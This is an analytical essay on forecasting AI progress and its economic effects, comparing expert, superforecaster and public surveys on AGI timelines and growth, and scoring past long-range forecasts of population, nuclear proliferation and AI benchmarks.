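The two forecasters' growth forecasts differ by 1.4 percentage points. Their probabilities for the AI scenario differ by 30 points, and on average they think it would add 3 points of growth, so their disagreement about its likelihood accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points of the gap. They also differ by 2 points on how much growth it would add, and their average probability for it is 25%, so that disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points. Evidence about AI progress would do more to resolve their disagreement than evidence about how economies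 absorb technology.

Researchers disagree about which part is larger. Karger and colleagues quote the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". They designed their survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, partly to test this claim, and the results contradict it.

### Economists, AI experts and the public

Karger and colleagues analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 at AI companies and 25 in policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, and the team later excluded some of them. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

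Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly companies would adopt it. The median answers for growth in 2045–49 and for labor force participation in 2050 were:

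| Group | Growth, overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall | Participation if AI progress is rapid | Support for a federal job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 13.7% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 28.9% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% |

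The economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts differ by half a percentage point overall but by 1.8 points when both groups assume rapid progress, so they disagree more than is apparent from the overall forecasts. The disagreement seems to come from the economists' expectation of slow and uneven adoption, the reason they cited most often in their written answers. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

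The last column is better evidence of a difference in values. Members of the public were four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups' economic forecasts were fairly similar. People with similar forecasts can evidently disagree about what the government should do, so a planner shouldn't infer people's forecasts from their policy views, or the reverse.

The close agreement on growth for the next few years may partly come from the questionnaire. All four groups' overall medians for 2025–29 were 2.4 or 2.5%, and the latest growth figure was 2.4%. The survey page displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have anchored on it.

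To measure the sources of the spread, the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and split the pooled variance into four parts. For the economists, the shares were:

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario's likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
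| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Only about 2% of their disagreement about growth in 2030 comes from differences over how likely rapid AI progress is, even though those estimates varied widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more.

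That 2% is somewhat too low, because the team had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17% to 60%, and merging the scenarios counts this as disagreement about outcomes. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. By a rough calculation, separating the scenarios would raise the share of disagreement that concerns AI progress from 2% to about 10%, which still supports the team's conclusion.

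A more important limit is that the result depends on how much people expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. The figures in the table imply that the pooled economists expect it to add about one percentage point. If they expected ten points and nothing else changed, their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is would count for 100 times as much and exceed their present disagreement about outcomes. Cunningham's claim could therefore be wrong about these economists but right about a debate that includes people who expect AI to make the economy grow by 30% a year. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme expectations.

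They also note that two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, which would make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. Respondents' written reasons suggest that this was a small problem, since those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Another sample, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, supports the finding. In February 2026, its members gave rapid progress a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

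### The sceptical and the concerned

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the source of a much larger gap by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The median forecast for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

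Answering one of the best questions found in the project would narrow the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point out of 20, on average. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The groups may have very different models of what happens after 2030, or their views may depend on something that evidence hardly affects.

The two groups seem to differ more about how soon and in what form AI could do great harm than about whether it could. The institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms from AI, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. If the sceptics were simply more optimistic in general, their answer should have been far lower here as well.

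But the agreement may be weaker than it looks. Few people have a worked-out view of the next thousand years, and answers of 30 and 40% could partly reflect ignorance, like the 50% answers described above. The institute could check by asking about 200, 500 and 2,000 years as well. If the answers barely changed with the time span, they would be weak evidence of what anyone believes.

### Digital minds: who answers, and how many billions

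Selection can skew a whole field's answers in one direction. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such systems will exist by 2050. But people who think the idea is absurd rarely study it and are less likely to answer a survey about it.

Self-selection can have a large effect on a survey's results. If only 20% of researchers with relevant knowledge think digital minds are likely by 2050, but they are five times as likely as the others to take part, they will make up 56% of the respondents. Adding respondents from the same circles won't correct this, but a random sample from wider fields, such as neuroscience and computer science, would help.

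Many respondents also expected that, within about a decade of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for well-being as billions of people. Forecasts of such large quantities are very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. A population of programs that starts with one and doubles every six months reaches about a million after ten years, but if it doubles every three months, it reaches about a trillion. Two experts whose assumed doubling times differ by only three months would therefore seem to disagree fundamentally.

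Huge answers can also dominate the mean, as they did with the dates for full automation of labor. If ten experts forecast a million digital minds and an eleventh forecasts a million billion, the ordinary mean is about 90 trillion, or one eleventh of the largest answer. The geometric mean is about 7 million, and the median is a million. An organiser should ask separately about the starting date, the growth rate and the limit, because a single total can't show where the experts disagree.

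### 2027 or 2050?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast much earlier dates for advanced AI than most expert surveys. The group expected that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term refers to AI so capable that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

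The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centred on the 2030s in early 2026. The main dates on offer were:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
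| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one occupation, so it can arrive well before a machine that does everything. But AI that automates all white-collar work is about as demanding a milestone as the institute's AGI, which must outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 at around 50%. The median expert's answers imply only a 20% chance of the institute's AGI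 by 2039, after allowing for the one in five chance that it doesn't arrive this century. The institute's AGI must also be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel must accept that it qualifies. These conditions could add some years, but hardly two decades.

The conditions also differ. The 2027 forecast for the superhuman researcher assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development, while the expert panel's probabilities have to allow for a slowdown. If the 50% for white-collar work rests on the same assumption, and a slowdown would rule out that outcome before 2028, then a 50% chance of a slowdown would lower the figure to 25%, and a 90% chance would lower it to 5%. The condition could therefore explain a good part of the gap only for someone who thinks a slowdown is very likely.

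Lifland and colleagues themselves stress new evidence as the reason. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

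However, METR's report can't explain most of the gap. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the earliest dates, already gave the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. METR's findings moved his forecast by a year or two, but it already differed from the expert panel's by about two decades. The panel answered before the report came out, and some of its members may have changed their forecasts since.

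Outsiders can't fully check the evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important part, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, and their stance towards AI companies and their evaluators can easily affect that decision.

Other data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the AI OpenAI and Google use internally handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. The length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts imply. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. His findings and METR's could both be right, because AI can speed up progress on well-defined tests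 and still struggle with messy work. What the findings imply for AI research depends on how much of that research is messy.

Forecasters also use different models. The AI Futures Project long based its dates on the length of task that AI can complete. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report strong disagreement about whether that length grows faster than exponentially, and say this can lead to vastly different predictions.

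People with the same data can reasonably forecast very different dates for the same AI milestone, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI can do eight-hour tasks, and that length doubles in the next four months. If every doubling takes four months, AI will reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 32 months. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, it will get there in 19 months. For tasks of 200,000 hours, the wait is 58 months at the constant rate and 24 months at the accelerating one. If the doublings keep speeding up this way, the wait never exceeds 27 months, however long the task. The two curves are hard to tell apart from a few early doublings.

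In November the group used several other methods, which gave median dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods extend the same recent speed-up, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the speed-up is temporary, or if the test scores exaggerate it, most of the methods will be wrong for the same reason.

Nobody has measured how much stance contributes. Mother Jones describes the people most alarmed about AI as a small group whose premises many others dispute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But a fixed stance doesn't explain why they keep changing their dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because he lowered the requirement for the milestone, a judgment about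 definitions that readers could mistake for new evidence about AI.

Definitions and conditions probably account for some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, and most of the rest probably comes from different models of whether AI research will speed itself up. Organisers could test this by giving both groups the institute's definition of AGI, telling them to assume that METR's estimate is correct and that nobody slows development down, and asking for the probability of AGI by 2030. If the answers moved close together, the groups had mainly disagreed about the evidence and the conditions. If the answers stayed far apart, the organisers would need to ask about the next steps in the argument, such as how much a doubling in research speed shortens the wait for the next doubling.

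## Long-range forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can yet tell whether the AI forecasts for 2027 or those for 2050 are closer to the truth, but many older long-range forecasts have reached their target dates. Researchers can score surprisingly few of them. The American foundation Open Philanthropy, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, explains that forecasters often worded them too vaguely to judge. Forecasts about population, world politics and AI have clearer records.

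### Population: good for the world, worse for countries

In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (US National Research Council, 2000) compared this projection with the UN's latest estimate at the time, 6.06 billion, and found it 3.6% too high. The UN's later projections for 2000 were 1 to 7% too high, and the least accurate was made in 1968. The forecast from RAND's 1963–64 population panel was about a sixth too low.

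The 3.6% error over four decades understates how far off the UN's demographers were, because they already knew roughly how many people were alive in 1958. They had to forecast the growth, which was about 3.2 billion, and they missed that by 7%.

Estimates of past population also change. The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 to about 6.15 billion, which reduces the error in the 1958 forecast to about 2%. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, gives examples of larger corrections. The UN raised its estimate of China's population by 100 million after a census in 1953. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million.

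Keilman separates errors in the starting data from errors in the assumptions. Suppose a projection starts with 5% too many people aged 35–39, and five years later has 8% too many in the same group, now aged 40–44. He subtracts the first error from the second and attributes the remaining three percentage points to wrong assumptions about deaths and migration. The National Research Council found that errors in the starting population explained at least 60% of the bias in five-year projections, but only about 10% in 30-year ones.

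Projections for single countries were much less accurate than those for the world. The average error was 4.8% after five years and grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years, reaching 17% after 30. Errors were largest for small countries. In 20-year projections, the average error was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with at least 100 million.

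Population projections are more accurate for the world than for single countries, partly because migration doesn't change the world total. If a million more people than expected move from Mexico to the United States, both countries' projections are wrong but the world's is not. Migration matters a lot for single countries, since the UN and the World Bank predicted even its direction correctly only 60% of the time. Another reason is that countries with at least 100 million people, which have the most accurate projections, hold about 60% of the world's population.

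The remaining reason is that errors for different countries partly cancel out. If forecasts for 200 equally large countries were each off by 17%, independently of one another, the world total would typically be off by only 1.2%. The actual errors in the world total for 2000 were often larger, partly because China and India have over a third of the world's people, and partly because forecasters made the same mistake about many countries at once. Fertility in several countries fell faster than forecasters expected.

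A forecast can also be accurate for the total population but wrong for age groups. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12% too many children under 5 and 12% too few people aged 80 or over. These errors offset each other in the total, but they mislead anyone planning schools or pensions. Keilman concludes from earlier studies of industrialised countries that forecasts of age structure were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years.

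More recent projections have also tended to overestimate births. *Evaluation and analysis of the projected population of China* compares nine sets of projections with China's actual population from 2010 to 2020. Most of the nine showed nearly steady growth and missed a slowdown that began in 2017. The UN's figures were too high, but four of the nine sets were too low for most of the decade.

The Danube Institute, a Hungarian think tank, compared the UN's 2022 projections for 2024 with the UN's 2024 figures. The projections underestimated the total population by 0.47% and overestimated the number of children under 4 by 1.38%. Both errors are small, but the second matters more for a forecast of 2100 because today's young children will have most of the next generation's babies.

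### Politics: where experts beat a simple rule

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts on two slow-changing subjects in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). One was whether countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The other was whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

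The team compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always gives a 0% chance of change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where change actually happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the second rule has an unfair advantage. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Subject and time span | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
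|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat the simple rules and the non-experts over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts, so they were not simply alarmists. On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but experts had no advantage over non-experts. The follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that the experts' lead on nuclear weapons grew with the time span.

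The study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that some people can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only 15 experts answered the nuclear questions, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

A simple rule would have scored almost as well as the experts. Tetlock and colleagues give North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya as examples of countries with active nuclear weapons programmes. Someone who in 1997 gave each of these five a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and every other country on the list 0%, would have scored 0.06, better than the non-experts' 0.08 and slightly worse than the experts' 0.05. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, could reproduce the experts'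 forecasts. Expertise may therefore consist mainly of knowing which facts matter, which is useful but less impressive than predicting 25 years of diplomacy.

### AI milestones, 2016–2025

AI Impacts' survey of 2016 asked researchers when machines would reach 32 narrow milestones. Several have now come due or arrived early:

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
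| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | The company DeepSeek reported a near-perfect score in 2025 |

When Patrick Levermore scored the milestones in early 2023, he judged that the researchers' forecasts implied nine successes by then and that ten had occurred. He also found that shortening or lengthening all the forecast waits by a factor of 1.5 would have made the scores worse, so the forecasts were not consistently too slow at that point. The largest misses came later, in language and mathematics, while a manual task took longer than expected.

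Four of the 38 settled questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about AI systems' results on tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants gave these probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
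| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters still matched the experts' accuracy over all 38 questions, partly because they were less optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters may expect less change on every subject, which would explain why they were closer on hydrogen but further off on AI.

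Individual participants also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group's median did much better than the individuals, but there was no sign that it beat trend extension. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour these simple methods. Even so, the result means that planners should start a forecast of the next three years from the trend, and that experts who depart from it need good reasons.

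### The expert panel and Todd's review of 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews more recent forecasts, including those from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025. The results he reports include FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) and METR's 80% time horizon (the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time).

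| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
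| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that nearly everyone expected slower AI progress than occurred, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer. Company leaders were the main exception, and he says what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

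Todd scores his own forecasts and chooses which forecasts to discuss, so his review is weaker evidence than a scored tournament. But his ranking of experts above superforecasters matches the institute's scoring of the 2022 tournament's four AI questions. He also reports his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which was too high or may soon prove to be.

Checking forecasts before their deadline can make progress look faster than expected when it isn't. In 2026, some milestones forecast for 2030 will have arrived early, but none can have arrived late yet, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to have underestimated progress. A collection of striking early successes therefore deserves less weight. This bias can't explain the result on the work-task question, whose deadline has passed, or the size of the FrontierMath miss.

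In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. No independent mathematicians have yet verified the proof, and Todd expects that formal validation could take several years. Organisers should leave this question unscored until the proof is validated.

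Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy have been much more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. This was fairly easy to get right, however, because even $100 billion a year in AI revenue is only about 0.3% of American output. AI companies could therefore beat every revenue forecast without visibly changing growth.

### Correcting a forecast with past errors

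If a forecaster's past errors follow a pattern, an organiser can correct new forecasts for it. This is called recalibration. Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*, do this for fertility in Finland up to 2070. Their model assumes that women will gradually stop postponing births, which raises the birth rate. They first ran it on old data from Finland, Sweden and Norway, pretending not to know what happened next, and measured each error as

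$$s = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual fertility}}{\text{forecast fertility}}\right)$$

They then fitted a distribution to these errors that can be lopsided and can widen with the time span. Each quantile of the new forecast is the model's central forecast $\hat y$ multiplied by the matching past error:

$$y_q = \hat y \, e^{s_q}$$

In an invented example, the model forecasts 1.60 children per woman for 2050. In past forecasts made that far ahead, actual fertility was at least 30% below the forecast in 2.5% of cases, at least 8% below it in half, and more than 8% above it in 2.5%. The corrected median is therefore 1.60 × 0.92 = 1.47, and the corrected 95% range runs from 1.12 to 1.73. The correction also moves each simulated path to the same quantile of the corrected distribution, so a path at the model's 90% quantile moves to the corrected 90% quantile. Pension planners can then still use complete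 paths.

The correction lowered the median fertility forecast for 2070 from 1.56 to 1.44, because the model had usually overestimated fertility. It widened the model's 95% range in the first years, when its ranges had been far too narrow, but narrowed the 2070 range from 1.20–2.03 to roughly 1.1–1.7.

When Duerst and colleagues tested the method on past data, the uncorrected 95% ranges contained the true value only 73% of the time, while the corrected ranges contained it 91% of the time and were narrower on average. This is a large improvement, but much of the test data overlapped with the data used to measure the errors, and only Denmark's data were entirely new. The four countries also have similar histories, so the test provides little evidence about a kind of decline that none of them has yet experienced.

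An organiser can also use a forecaster's past errors to correct forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster expected three AI milestones after 4, 6 and 10 years, and they arrived after 2, 4 and 5. They came three years early on average, so the organiser could shorten a new forecast of 20 years to 17. But the error was largest for the longest forecast, which suggests correcting by a ratio instead. The actual waits were 50%, 67% and 50% of the forecast waits, and the geometric mean of these percentages is 55%. Correcting by that ratio shortens the 20-year forecast to 11 years.

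We can't tell from three past forecasts which correction is right, but the choice changes the date by six years. Using the ratio usually makes more sense if the error comes from misjudging the speed of progress, because that error grows with the time until the event. But it also means assuming that a pattern seen over ten years or less will hold over a period twice as long.

### How many tests do the AI misses contain?

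A long list of forecasting errors is weaker evidence if the errors share a cause than if they are independent. Todd traces his largest errors to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would continue. He often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, and the new trend continued. That mistake would have made anyone's forecasts too low for mathematics, programming and task length.

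The tournament's four AI questions give a rough measure of how strongly the results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities for the four outcomes would give about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, favouring the experts by 65 to 1. If all four results had a single cause and count as one test, a reasonable summary is the geometric average of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities, which is just under 3 to 1. The strength of the evidence lies between these figures, probably nearer the lower one, because the same advances in language models helped with all four tests.

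Suppose a planner had trusted the two groups equally before these results and averaged their median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, to get 1.7%. Evidence favoring the group with the higher estimate by 3 to 1 would raise the average to 2.3%, and evidence favoring it by 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%. Even the strongest reading of the near-term results wouldn't double the long-run estimate. Both revised averages also assume that the group that is right about test scores is right about extinction, which is far from certain.

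The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-run risks, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would hardly change the overall estimates.

Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of such a war within 25 years at 11%, and non-experts put it at 18%. No such war occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, and their scores on the first 25 years don't help to choose between these longer forecasts.

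### From test scores to society

Long-run forecasts about AI mostly concern its effects on work, growth and human survival. Errors in forecasting test scores may lead to smaller errors in forecasting these effects, because a system can double its score on programming problems while companies take years to reorganise their work around it. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected this delay, and their forecasts for the first years have not yet been proved wrong.

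This argument has limits too. The panel underestimated two real-world measures, revenue and the use of AI at work, as well as test scores. Both slow and fast forecasts would also include small effects on GDP in the first few years. The GDP figures up to 2026 are consistent even with AI transforming the economy in the 2030s, so a planner shouldn't treat them as evidence for the slow forecast over the fast one.

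### A bias can change direction

Past errors are a poor guide to correcting later forecasts when the direction of the error changes. The UN's first two projections from 1950 underestimated population growth, but its projections from 1958 onwards overestimated the population in 2000. A demographer who had raised every later projection to correct for the first error would have made them worse.

The errors in AI forecasts have also changed direction. RAND's automation panel of 1963–64 expected broadly capable machines decades too soon, whereas forecasters in 2022 expected high scores on tests of reasoning too late. If the organisers in 2022 had corrected for RAND's error, they would have moved the forecast dates even later.

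Forecasters with the best record over one period may owe part of it to luck. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the nuclear-war scores for an imagined world in which such a war broke out between 1997 and 2007. The experts' average Brier score would have risen from 0.01 to 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Their low estimates look good today partly because no such war happened. The same could be true of superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, since anyone who gives a rare disaster a tiny probability will have an excellent record until it occurs.

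### The case for using the record anyway

Some researchers would rather apply a doubtful correction to a forecast than none. Tetlock and colleagues describe this position as meliorism, the view that long-range forecasting is fallible but can improve. Its defenders reply to sceptics that giving past performance no weight implies certainty that the future will be completely unlike the past. A planner who leaves a forecast uncorrected is in effect choosing a correction of zero, also without evidence.

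This is a good reason to correct a forecast somewhat, but not by the full measured bias. In the earlier example, the actual waits averaged 55% of the forecast waits. Suppose the planner had no prior reason to think the forecaster's dates were too early or too late, and that the three milestones count as a single test about as uncertain as the planner's prior view. The best estimate of the bias is then halfway between no correction and the full correction on a ratio scale. This is the square root of 0.55, or about 74%, which shortens the 20-year forecast to about 15 years.

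If the planner also thinks that only half of a short-run bias would persist over 20 years, the ratio becomes 86% and the forecast becomes 17 years. The correction should shrink further for a forecast of 2100, because its method and subject may both be unlike those that produced the errors.

Organisers can measure how far a correction for near-term bias should shrink at longer range. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The same people will then have scores at about three years and at eight. If those who underestimated AI progress by 2025 also underestimated it for 2030, the institute will have its first direct estimate of how much of a near-term bias persists at longer range.
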